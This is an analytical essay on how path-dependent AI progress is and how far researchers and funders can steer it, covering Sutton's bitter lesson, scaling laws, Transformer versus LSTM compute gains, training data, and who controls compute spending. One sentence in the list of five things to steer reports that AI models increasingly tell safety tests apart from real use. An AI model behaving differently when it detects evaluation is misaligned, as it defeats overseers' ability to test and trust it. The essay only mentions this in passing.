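# How path-dependent AI progress is, and how far researchers and funders can direct it

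## What the bitter lesson says, and what it would mean to steer AI

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is path-dependent to the extent that AI systems were shaped by the particular events that led to them, such as who funded what, which chips were on sale, and which idea caught on first. Researchers choosing topics and funders choosing projects need to know whether a different choice would change how AI turns out. One extreme view is that it would not, because cheap computing and commercial demand would produce much the same systems anyway. The opposite view is that present systems owe a great deal to early accidents, and that a modest push at the right moment could have sent the field in another direction.

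Much of the current argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton published in March 2019. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton compares two ways of building an AI system. A hand-built method relies on rules or features that people wrote from their own understanding of the task, such as a description of a strong pawn structure in a chess program. A general method needs little of that knowledge and improves with more compute, the calculation used to develop, train or run a system. Sutton names search and learning as two general methods that seem to him to scale without limit. In search, a program works through very many possible moves or answers, and in learning, it adjusts itself in response to data or experience. He concludes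 from 70 years of AI research that general methods are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

He draws this from the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where he sees the same four steps:

1. Researchers try to build their own knowledge into the system.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. Over a longer period the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
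4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, which he treats as a generalisation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Most researchers have nevertheless worked as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways left to improve a system. That assumption does little harm during a typical project, but it is badly wrong over a slightly longer period. Each researcher can therefore make sensible choices for the current project while the field keeps repeating a mistake.

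A team could pursue both approaches, but Sutton thinks they compete in practice, because time spent on one is unavailable for the other and people grow attached to what they have invested in. Hand-built parts also complicate a system and make it harder to use more compute later. So he advises researchers to stop building in what people have discovered about space, objects or other agents. He thinks these things are endlessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover that complexity.

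Readers have drawn conclusions from the essay that Sutton does not state. He gives no advice to funders and does not discuss how AI companies should be financed or structured. He mentions the US defence research agency DARPA only as the sponsor of a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s. He uses the word "inevitably" once, about the arrival of more computation, not of any particular AI system. A popular slogan, "Scale Is All You Need", nevertheless grew up around the essay. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, disputes the slogan, arguing that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress or guide future research. Others read the essay as a business strategy. Michael Nielsen, in undated notes on the essay that he wrote as a self-described non-expert outsider, quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen on the AI company OpenAI. Branwen thought that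 OpenAI had bet on simple methods at very large scale, and had added a for-profit arm because it needed investors to pay for the compute.

The conclusion that nobody can steer AI follows from Sutton's thesis only with at least two more premises: that nobody can control the growth of compute, and that general methods are so similar that the choice among them hardly matters. Both premises could be false even if Sutton is entirely right, and the second looks doubtful when one compares two general methods closely.

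### Networks, training and scaling laws

Today's leading AI systems rest on neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units that loosely resemble the neurons of a brain. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training is the process that sets the weights: the network makes a prediction from an example, an algorithm measures the error, and it adjusts the weights a little to reduce it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe training runs that repeat this over billions or trillions of examples and take weeks or months. Researchers count the compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. (Some writers also use "compute" for the chips and data centres themselves.)

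A network's architecture is the way its units are connected and how information moves through them. Before 2017, many language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, which reads a text one item at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the input that matter most for interpreting each word. It has since become the dominant architecture in language modelling.

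LSTMs and Transformers are both general methods in Sutton's sense. They learn from data and improve with more compute, so his thesis gives no reason to prefer either. Yet the choice between them mattered a great deal. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds at a range of sizes and measured how many times more compute the LSTM needed to match the Transformer, a ratio called the compute-equivalent gain. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. The team estimates that the gap was about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017, so the choice of architecture mattered more as developers used more compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used data on 230 existing models and found a smaller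 but still large gain, equivalent to nearly two years of the field's progress in algorithms.

The 77-fold figure is an extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million weights, tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a Transformer with present-day refinements against a plain pre-2017 LSTM, leaving out later LSTM variants. They found that the refinements barely changed how the Transformer scales, but their experiment cannot show how good recurrent networks would be today if the field had spent the years since 2017 improving them.

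A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to measurements of this sort. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen data, and C is the amount of compute (or data, or the size of the model). L∞ is a floor that L cannot go below, however large C is, and A and α are positive constants. In many language-model experiments α is small, so large multiples of compute produce modest improvements. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part of the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. The formula is an empirical fit over the range people have tested, and α differs between set-ups.

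A scaling law also doesn't predict when AI will reach a given level of performance. It relates performance to compute, and someone still has to decide to buy the compute. Two worlds with the same scaling law could reach the same loss decades apart.

### Accident, destiny and control

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones, and not only on which option is best. Technological determinism here means the view that physical limits and incentives fix which technologies appear, and roughly when, whatever people choose. Path dependence is separate from control. AI progress could be more path-dependent without leaving more room for deliberate choice, so path dependence and determinism are not opposite ends of one scale.

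An outcome can depend on someone's choice without anyone having steered it. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) examined famous cases such as the QWERTY keyboard and the memory limit of early IBM personal computers. The people who made the first choices acted deliberately and for ordinary commercial reasons, but in most cases they completely failed to foresee what others would build on top. The Remington engineers who finished the first commercially successful QWERTY typewriters shaped a century of keyboards, but it would be odd to say they controlled that outcome, since they did not imagine touch-typing manuals.

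The reverse also happens, where the long-run outcome is fixed but much of the path to it is not. Scott Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, separates processes in which history affects what happens at each step from those in which it also affects the long run. His example of the first kind is the "manifest destiny" of the United States to expand across the continent. Even if that expansion was inevitable, he writes, earlier events would still have determined whether farmers, ranchers or trappers led the way, and whether the north or the south filled up first. Similarly, AI research might have been bound to end up with large learned models, but people's choices could still have moved the date by a decade or changed which architecture came first.

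Page uses a theorem about random processes to show how much someone must establish to claim lasting influence. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed chances of moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, its long-run pattern is the same wherever it starts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every year 30% of the research groups using hand-built methods switch to general ones, and 10% of the groups using general methods switch back. In the long run, 75% of groups will use general methods (0.3 divided by 0.3 + 0.1), however the field began. If a funder pays every group to use hand-built methods for a year and then stops, the effect fades, and five years later about 69% are using general methods. But if the funder permanently lowers the rate of switching to general methods from 30% to 10%, their long-run share falls to 50%. So even when the starting point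 doesn't affect the long-run outcome, people can steer by changing the standing conditions, though a one-time intervention won't have a lasting effect.

In other processes, early events permanently affect the outcome. For example, an urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is maroon, the chance of maroon on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second maroon raises it to 3/4. After many draws the proportions settle down, but they can settle at any ratio, such as 80 to 20 in one run and 63 to 37 in another. This is the most common illustration of path dependence. Page points out that only the number of draws of each colour matters here, not their order, and he would reserve the term for cases where order matters too.

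Lock-in is a state in which no single actor finds it worthwhile to leave the established option, even if another might be better. David says a system cannot leave this state without some outside force or shock, but he stresses that the established option may be the best one available. Evidence that AI research has locked in to an approach would therefore not show that the approach is a mistake. Nor would it show that the lock-in is permanent. David describes people who would be happier doing something else if everybody else did it too, and although none of them will change alone, they might change together.

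His advice to governments is milder than his critics expected. He wants them to keep options open for longer than markets would and to fund better information before a commitment becomes hard to reverse, but not to pick winners. For this to help in AI, someone has to recognise a choice between technical directions before the field has committed to one, which the typewriter engineers failed to do in their own field.

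### Five things to steer

"Steering AI" can mean at least five things, and an actor may have a lot of influence over one and none over another.

- Whether a technology is built at all. People might, for instance, never build an AI system that carries out AI research without human involvement.
- When it is built. The Transformer appeared in 2017; it might have appeared in 2014 or 2022.
- In what order it arrives relative to others. Evaluators might develop safety tests that a model cannot distinguish from real use before models learn to spot a test, or only afterwards. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has already become more common for models to tell the two apart.
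- In what form. Developers can train a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, or to answer straight away.
- For what use. The same model can find flaws in software for the people who will repair them or for the people who will break in.

Sutton's thesis is mostly about the form AI progress will take, and even there it is broad. Sutton expects search and learning to beat hand-written knowledge in the long run. His thesis gives a funder very little guidance on timing. Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that a purely self-taught chess program would have lost badly in 1997 to IBM's Deep Blue, which combined massive search with a great deal of expert chess knowledge. If he is right, a funder in the 1990s who backed only the self-taught approach, which eventually won, would have waited a long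 time for results.

The bitter lesson also leaves open what AI should be used for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but distinguishes knowing about a domain from specializing in it. As compute grows, the builders of a system that predicts how proteins fold need to know less about proteins, but the system still benefits from working on proteins specifically. Somebody still has to choose proteins over, say, advertising.

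### Three kinds of actor

One researcher controls little beyond their own time and choice of topic. If they decline to pursue an idea, it arrives later, when someone else develops it. With several other groups close behind, that delay may be a few months. Lack of compute also limits a researcher's influence, because a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues infer that recent algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large computing budgets over those with small ones.

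One funder or lab can do more. It can support an unfashionable line of work for years, buy chips, and decide what to release. The most powerful single actors are the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. There are few of them, partly because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. But if a lab holds back a product that people want, a rival may sell something similar. A lab probably has more control over the form of its own systems than over whether systems of that kind exist.

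Many actors together, such as governments that pass compatible laws or labs that accept a common limit, can change the conditions under which everyone works. Within the group, no rival then steps in to do what another member gives up. But the members must first reach an agreement, and then deal with whoever stays outside it. Bengio and colleagues write that the decisions of developers, governments, communities and individuals will shape the course of AI. They do not estimate how much any of these decisions can change. A group of governments could easily have a large effect on when a technology arrives, while one scientist could have almost none.

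## Why growing compute favours general methods

Sutton's claim is about what happens to rival methods as compute gets cheaper, and two straight lines are enough to show the basic mechanism. Suppose two programs compete at the same task, and each gains a fixed number of points whenever its compute grows tenfold:

score = a + b × log10(compute relative to today)

In this invented example, a is a method's score with today's compute and b is the number of points it gains per tenfold increase in compute. The hand-built method starts at a = 50 but has b = 2, because extra compute does little for it. The general method starts at a = 20 and has b = 8.

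| Compute relative to today | Hand-built score | General score | Years away if compute grows 1.4× a year | Years away if it grows 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 54 | 36 | 14 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 58 | 52 | 27 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 60 | 60 | 34 | 8 |
| 10,000,000 | 64 | 76 | 48 | 11 |

The general method closes the gap by six points with each tenfold increase in compute, so it needs five such increases to make up 30 points. The hand-built method is still the better choice for a three-year project, because even at the faster growth rate, compute rises only about 69-fold in that time, and the hand-built method leads by 54 to 35.

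Both growth rates correspond to real estimates. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that the compute behind chess programs grew by 38% a year between 1957 and 2019. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that compute for notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year in recent years. At the faster rate, the crossing comes 26 years earlier, but the same method still ends up ahead.

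That result depends on a and b staying fixed. If researchers instead keep writing new rules that add one point a year to the hand-built method, while nobody improves the general one, the outcome depends on how fast compute grows. At 1.4 times a year, the general method gains only about 0.9 points a year from its steeper line, so it never catches up. At 4.1 times a year, it gains 3.7 points a year and overtakes the hand-built method after about 11 years. So besides cheap compute, Sutton's conclusion requires either that the gains from built-in knowledge level off, as he observed, or that compute grows fast enough to outweigh them.

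Chess shows most clearly why the general method should have the steeper line. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean judging 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean judging a million. Each extra move of depth takes ten times the compute. If each one also adds about the same playing strength, strength rises with the logarithm of compute, as in the formula above. A program that applies a list of rules about pawn structure can't use a faster machine this way, because the machine only finishes applying the rules sooner.

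### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton supports his thesis with four histories. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by massive, deep search. Many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and they were dismayed and objected that "brute force" was not how people play. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game, but they succeeded only when they applied search at scale and let programs learn by playing themselves.

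In the speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems. They lost to entrants who used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that infers the most likely sequence of words or sounds in a recording. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later used even less human knowledge and even more compute. Vision researchers at first wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features, but have since replaced these with networks that learn their own features.

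Sutton tells these as stories, and doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from compute.

### How closely performance follows compute

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure this in five fields. They collected data on systems' performance and compute use, then fitted a line in which, as in the invented example, performance rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Elo, in the table below, is a rating scale for players. A difference of 242 points is about half the gap between a chess master and a grandmaster.

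| Field | What went with ten times the compute | Share of the variation in performance that compute explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather forecasting | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 73–94%, depending on how far ahead | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
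| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the time trend | 33 |

The evidence is much better for chess and weather, which have long, consistent records, than for protein folding and oil. The team went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable compute figures for only five systems. They had meant to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or too odd.

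"Explains" here is meant statistically, in that you can predict most of the difference between a chess program's rating and the average from how much compute it used. This doesn't show that compute caused 88% of the improvement, because programmers were also getting better during the same decades, and a line fitted to compute alone also captures the effect of anything that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they describe their result as covering computing power and, implicitly, the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They have a decent argument that compute is a real cause. Weather forecasters, for instance, test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they ask for a bigger computer. But that only shows that compute helps, not how large its share is.

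Thompson and colleagues also report evidence against the view that hardware accounts for nearly all the progress. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) limited how many positions the chess program Stockfish 8 could examine, then played it against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke estimated that Stockfish needed only 68 million instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level. An ordinary personal computer of 1994, with a 486 processor, could run 70 million. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to reach that level in 1997. On this estimate, the better software was worth a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

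Hippke did not run the program on a real 486 and gave it a modern amount of memory, so his results may overstate how well it would have played on one. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, also points out that some of the knowledge in modern chess programs came from running huge numbers of games on large computers. A program that could play well on a 1994 machine might therefore have been impossible to develop with the computers of that time.

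Christiano wanted to divide progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers better. That required running a new program on an old computer and an old program on a new one, and Hippke had done only the first. In the discussion that followed, Hippke guessed that algorithms accounted for about 70% of the Elo gained over 25 years and compute for about 30%. Hippke made this rough calculation before the full experiment, but 30% is far below the 88% for compute reported by Thompson and colleagues. The two figures can differ so much because Thompson and colleagues measured how closely ratings followed compute, while Hippke asked what better software adds when compute stays the same.

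Stockfish 8 was also a search program, and its developers mostly improved its search and the way it judged positions. Their work made a general method better, so it doesn't support the hand-built approach to chess. Since version 12, Stockfish has by default used a neural network to help judge positions, so learning now does some of what hand-written chess knowledge used to do. Hippke's data also contain something like the crossing in the invented example. On a slow machine, Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play at a rating of about 3,000, but on fast modern hardware, programs of Leela's type can beat conventional ones like Stockfish 8.

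### Why the Transformer gains more from scale

General methods compete with one another in the same way. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms let language-model developers in 2023 reach the same performance with about 22,000 times less compute than in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions and find how much of it came from scale-dependent improvements.

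They first tested the smaller refinements by replacing one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) or the way the network keeps track of word order. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on unseen text. Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, saved only the factor of 7.9 mentioned earlier. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so combining the results of separate experiments can badly overstate progress.

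Next they fitted the scaling law from the previous section to their training runs on networks of different sizes, the smallest with 1.6 million weights. The exponent α came out as follows:

- 0.093 for a Transformer with present-day refinements
- 0.089 for a Transformer with components from around 2017
- 0.067 for the LSTM

If the Transformer and the LSTM have the same loss floor, the compute the Transformer needs to match the loss of an LSTM trained with compute C grows as C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72, where 0.067 is the LSTM's scaling exponent and 0.093 is the Transformer's. The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by the Transformer's compute, so it grows as about C^0.28 and nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

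The team found one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the size of the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change without new training runs. They assumed that Chinchilla scaling is right and that developers had switched from the 2020 recommendation to the 2022 one, though for many models only the developer knows which was used.

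Extending all this to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times:

- 352 times from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer scaled by the 2020 recipe
- 3.7 times from the better split between model size and data
- about 2.6 times from everything else they included

These gains multiply, so the team compares their logarithms, which add. By that measure the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. (Comments from early 2026 often quote a total above 20,000, which comes from an earlier version of the work.)

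The figure of 352 is an extrapolation across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute, from small networks that the team trained in three days on eight graphics chips. Over that range, small errors in the exponents can change the total enormously. When the team varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while constraining the lines to match the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With a looser constraint, it ranged from 17 to over 2 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variant, so the finding that a couple of changes dominate and become more valuable with scale is much more reliable than any of the totals.

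Better settings might also have helped the LSTM. The team tuned its learning rate as carefully as the Transformer's, but found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. Settings can matter a lot. Researchers long thought an older optimiser was inherently worse for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

If the finding holds up, some of the measured progress in algorithms probably came from one large invention whose benefit grew with compute, rather than from a steady stream of inventions. If a lab had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then changed only its compute budget, its algorithm would seem to get better every year when measured against an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with a recent type of Transformer, whose advantage grows by about 63% a year measured against LSTMs but, on their assumptions, not at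 all measured against ordinary Transformers. At only around 10^16 FLOP, they think a decade of better algorithms may have brought just a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to hardware over ten years.

### The role of data

Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold estimate, largely accepted in a 2026 newsletter for the research group Epoch AI that scale-dependence had distorted estimates like his own. But he calls the extrapolation heroic, and notes that the degree of scale-dependence might change with scale, which experiments on tiny models could not reveal. He also thinks better training data explains much of what people have called algorithmic progress, partly because models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent inventions cannot easily explain.

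Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the data explanation directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a published collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. They evaluated the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, so a collection rich in educational prose had an advantage that it might not have on programming tests.

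Patel and Han warn against dismissing work on model design, because they think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible. As networks grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and designers spent much of their effort on removing those obstacles. An experiment on small models does not measure that benefit. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they could not detect the value of inventions that help a model handle long documents.

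Careful selection of data may follow Sutton's pattern, even though its reliance on human judgement seems to count against him. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites work that found that filtering helps small training runs but hurts very large ones, for which it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han suggest, plausibly, that a small model has little spare capacity and must learn from the best text, while a large one can take in almost everything and sort it out during training. If that is right, filtering has a high *a* and a low *b*. It could still matter for many years, because most developers don't work at the scale where it stops helping.

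Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated scale-dependence. They counted a fixed twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each token. Two other groups both found that this gain grows with compute, but their estimates of its size disagree badly. One put it at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20 times at the smaller budget of 10^20 FLOP, so I would not rely on either figure.

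### Where human design survived

Sutton chose his four cases after he knew how they had turned out. A fairer test would start from some past date, list all the rival methods in a field, sort them into general and hand-built without looking at the results, and then see which won. He also doesn't count the general methods that received more compute and still failed. Two of his cases are board games, which suit search and learning unusually well because the rules are exact, the winner is always clear, and a program can easily play itself millions of times.

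Weather forecasting fits his pattern less neatly. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. People worked out those equations, so the method contains a great deal of human knowledge, yet it has used growing compute very well. Thompson and colleagues report that the average error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the forecasters' computing power grew enormously. The knowledge of physics in these models did not stop them from improving with compute for 45 years, though learned forecasting systems may yet overtake them. Whether a method contains human knowledge is often related to whether it improves with compute, but one does not determine the other.

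The roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked Sutton's essay more directly in *A Better Lesson* (2019), about a week after it appeared. He starts from convolution, a design in which a network applies the same small filter to every part of an image. People chose this design because they knew that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thinks that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

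He then argues that the human work has changed rather than disappeared. Instead of writing rules for recognising a stop sign, people now collect and label millions of images, design the network and decide how to train it. He calls leaving this work out "sleight of hand". His example is a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in very different light. Engineers could build that ability in or gather enough labelled images to teach it, and Brooks counts both as putting in human knowledge.

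He is right about the labour, but it matters where the labour moves. A rule about stop signs helps only with stop signs, while a convolutional network can learn to recognise almost anything in an image. The Transformer's attention mechanism is more general still and has no rules of grammar built in. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few similar assumptions. In terms of the invented example, structure that raises a without lowering b is safe to build in. Built-in knowledge becomes a problem when it helps now but restricts what the system can learn later, and it's often hard to tell in advance which kind of knowledge will do this.

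Brooks also wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity and the money that only very large companies can spend. He thought these costs made the approach unsustainable, but companies have so far kept paying for larger training runs. His complaint that individuals and university departments could no longer afford to take part still holds.

### Sutton's case against language models

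Sutton does not share the common view that large language models are the best proof of the bitter lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that these models clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn by predicting what people wrote. He expects them to run into the limits of the available text and to be replaced by better systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens. If he is right, language models would be another example of the lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken by a more general one.

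Patel asked Sutton why researchers shouldn't start with a language model, which already contains a lot of knowledge, and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could have started from human knowledge in every one of his historical cases, and that in practice this had always turned out badly. As in his essay, he blamed this on people's attachment to the approach they began with, though he said he was speculating. He also argued that predicting the next word gives a model no goal in the outside world, so in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether it did the right thing.

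When Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case. A system can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computation alone, but it has to learn how the physical world behaves.

Developers have since taken the approach Patel described much further. They give a model trained on human text problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This is reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, applied to a language model. Forethought thinks it probably produced the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Models trained this way can do advanced mathematics, write and test software, and use other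 programs to carry out long tasks, well beyond what GPT-3 or GPT-4 could manage. Forethought also suspects that the method depends on scale, because a model must solve some of the problems, by luck or skill, before training has any successes to strengthen.

This record counts against Sutton's claim that a language model is the wrong place to start, but it supports his broader view that learning from trial and error would bring large gains. It doesn't test his prediction that a system not built on human text will eventually do better, because he gave no date. Both he and the people he criticises can interpret the same results as consistent with the bitter lesson.

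### How much choice is left among general methods

Growing compute favours methods that keep improving as people use more compute on them. Search and learned networks have done this in many fields, while methods that depend on many task-specific rules mostly have not. Hand-written rules are unlikely to become the main way of building capable AI again while compute keeps growing quickly.

Within the favoured class, the pressure depends on how the slopes compare. If two designs have the same slope but one needs twice as much compute, a developer whose compute grows 4.1-fold a year will stay about six months behind by using the worse design. A funder who prefers that design for some other reason, perhaps because people can inspect it more easily, could close the gap by doubling the budget. Most of the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested make a difference of this size or less. A 352-fold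 disadvantage puts a developer about four years behind, and the gap keeps widening when the slopes differ. Very few people would accept a gap that large for long.

Growing compute also can't help a method that nobody has tried at scale. In the invented example, the general method looks hopeless today, at 20 points against 50, and someone has to pay for several large increases in compute before its advantage shows. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than current ones in small experiments but better in large ones. If such algorithms exist, researchers with small budgets will tend to discard them, and the few organisations that can afford large experiments will decide which ones to test again. These organisations don't yet know the slopes, so they may choose for other reasons, such as whether a design runs well on the chips they already own or whether their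 staff already understand it.

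## Who decides how fast compute grows

Sutton's argument depends on a steady supply of new computation, which he says "inevitably becomes available". But the compute used to train the largest models grows both because chips deliver more calculation per dollar and because developers spend more. Only the improvement in chips looks at all inevitable, since developers choose how much to spend.

The historical growth rate for each comes from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a set of slides by Thompson, lead author of the study of chess and weather forecasting. Compounding these rates gives the five-year figures.

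| Source of growth | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 1.4× | 5× |
| Higher spending | 3.6× | 605× |
| Both together | 5.0× | about 3,250× |

Spending accounts for 79% of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Sutton drew his lesson from a slower era, when compute for chess programs grew 38% a year, almost exactly what better hardware alone would give. If every developer froze its budget, compute would still grow 1.4-fold a year, but a tenfold increase would take about seven years instead of 17 months. So Sutton is probably right that much more compute arrives eventually, but its recent growth has been fast mostly because people decided to spend more.

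Thompson uses the same rates to compare two hypothetical developers. One raises its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the other spends a constant $1,000 a year, and both use the latest chips and algorithms. The gap between their models, measured in loss, widens for a few years and then narrows, because the returns to extra compute diminish. If this is right, big investors mostly decide when a capability arrives and who has it first. But Thompson assumes that better algorithms give both developers the same 2.8-fold gain each year. If most of that gain depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the developer with $1,000 would get much less of it and take longer to catch up.

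### Moore's law as a plan

Even the improvement in chips was partly planned. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and guessed that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling period to two years. No law of physics sets this timetable. Each new generation of chips needs new optics, chemicals and test equipment from many separate companies, and no supplier wants to finish its part years before the others.

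The US chip industry dealt with this problem in the 1990s by publishing a roadmap, which became international later in the decade. It set out how small chip features should be in each coming year and what suppliers would have to deliver to make that possible. It marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. The US Defense Department also helped by paying about half the cost of Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers, from the late 1980s.

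A timetable that everyone believes tends to come true, because chip makers that expect their rivals to meet it have to meet it too, and suppliers can invest in new machines knowing roughly when customers will want them. Keeping to the schedule took more and more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

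Nobody knows how much more slowly chips would have improved without the roadmap. The industry's planning could influence when smaller transistors arrived, but only because smaller transistors turned out to work. Around 2005, processor speeds largely stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot, and coordination didn't fix that.

### Who approves the spending

Five companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (which owns Google) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Only part of this money goes to training. It also pays for computers that serve customers, and a good part of Amazon's spending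 is unrelated to AI.

Very few people have the final say over these budgets. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together long held a majority at Alphabet in the same way, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. These four could in principle outvote all other shareholders at companies responsible for more than half of the $828 billion. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, so their executives depend more on the patience of ordinary investors.

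That patience matters more as the companies run short of cash. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion left after their investments in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). In the third quarter, all of the five biggest spenders except Microsoft spent more than they took in. The companies are borrowing more, which also gives lenders some influence. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of alarm at this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from Intel.

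The companies have also made it harder to change course. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports a Bloomberg count of commitments to data centres, leases and energy by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet alone has committed over $1 trillion. A chief executive who lost faith in AI next year would still have to honour or renegotiate many of these contracts, which is a mild form of lock-in that the companies chose.

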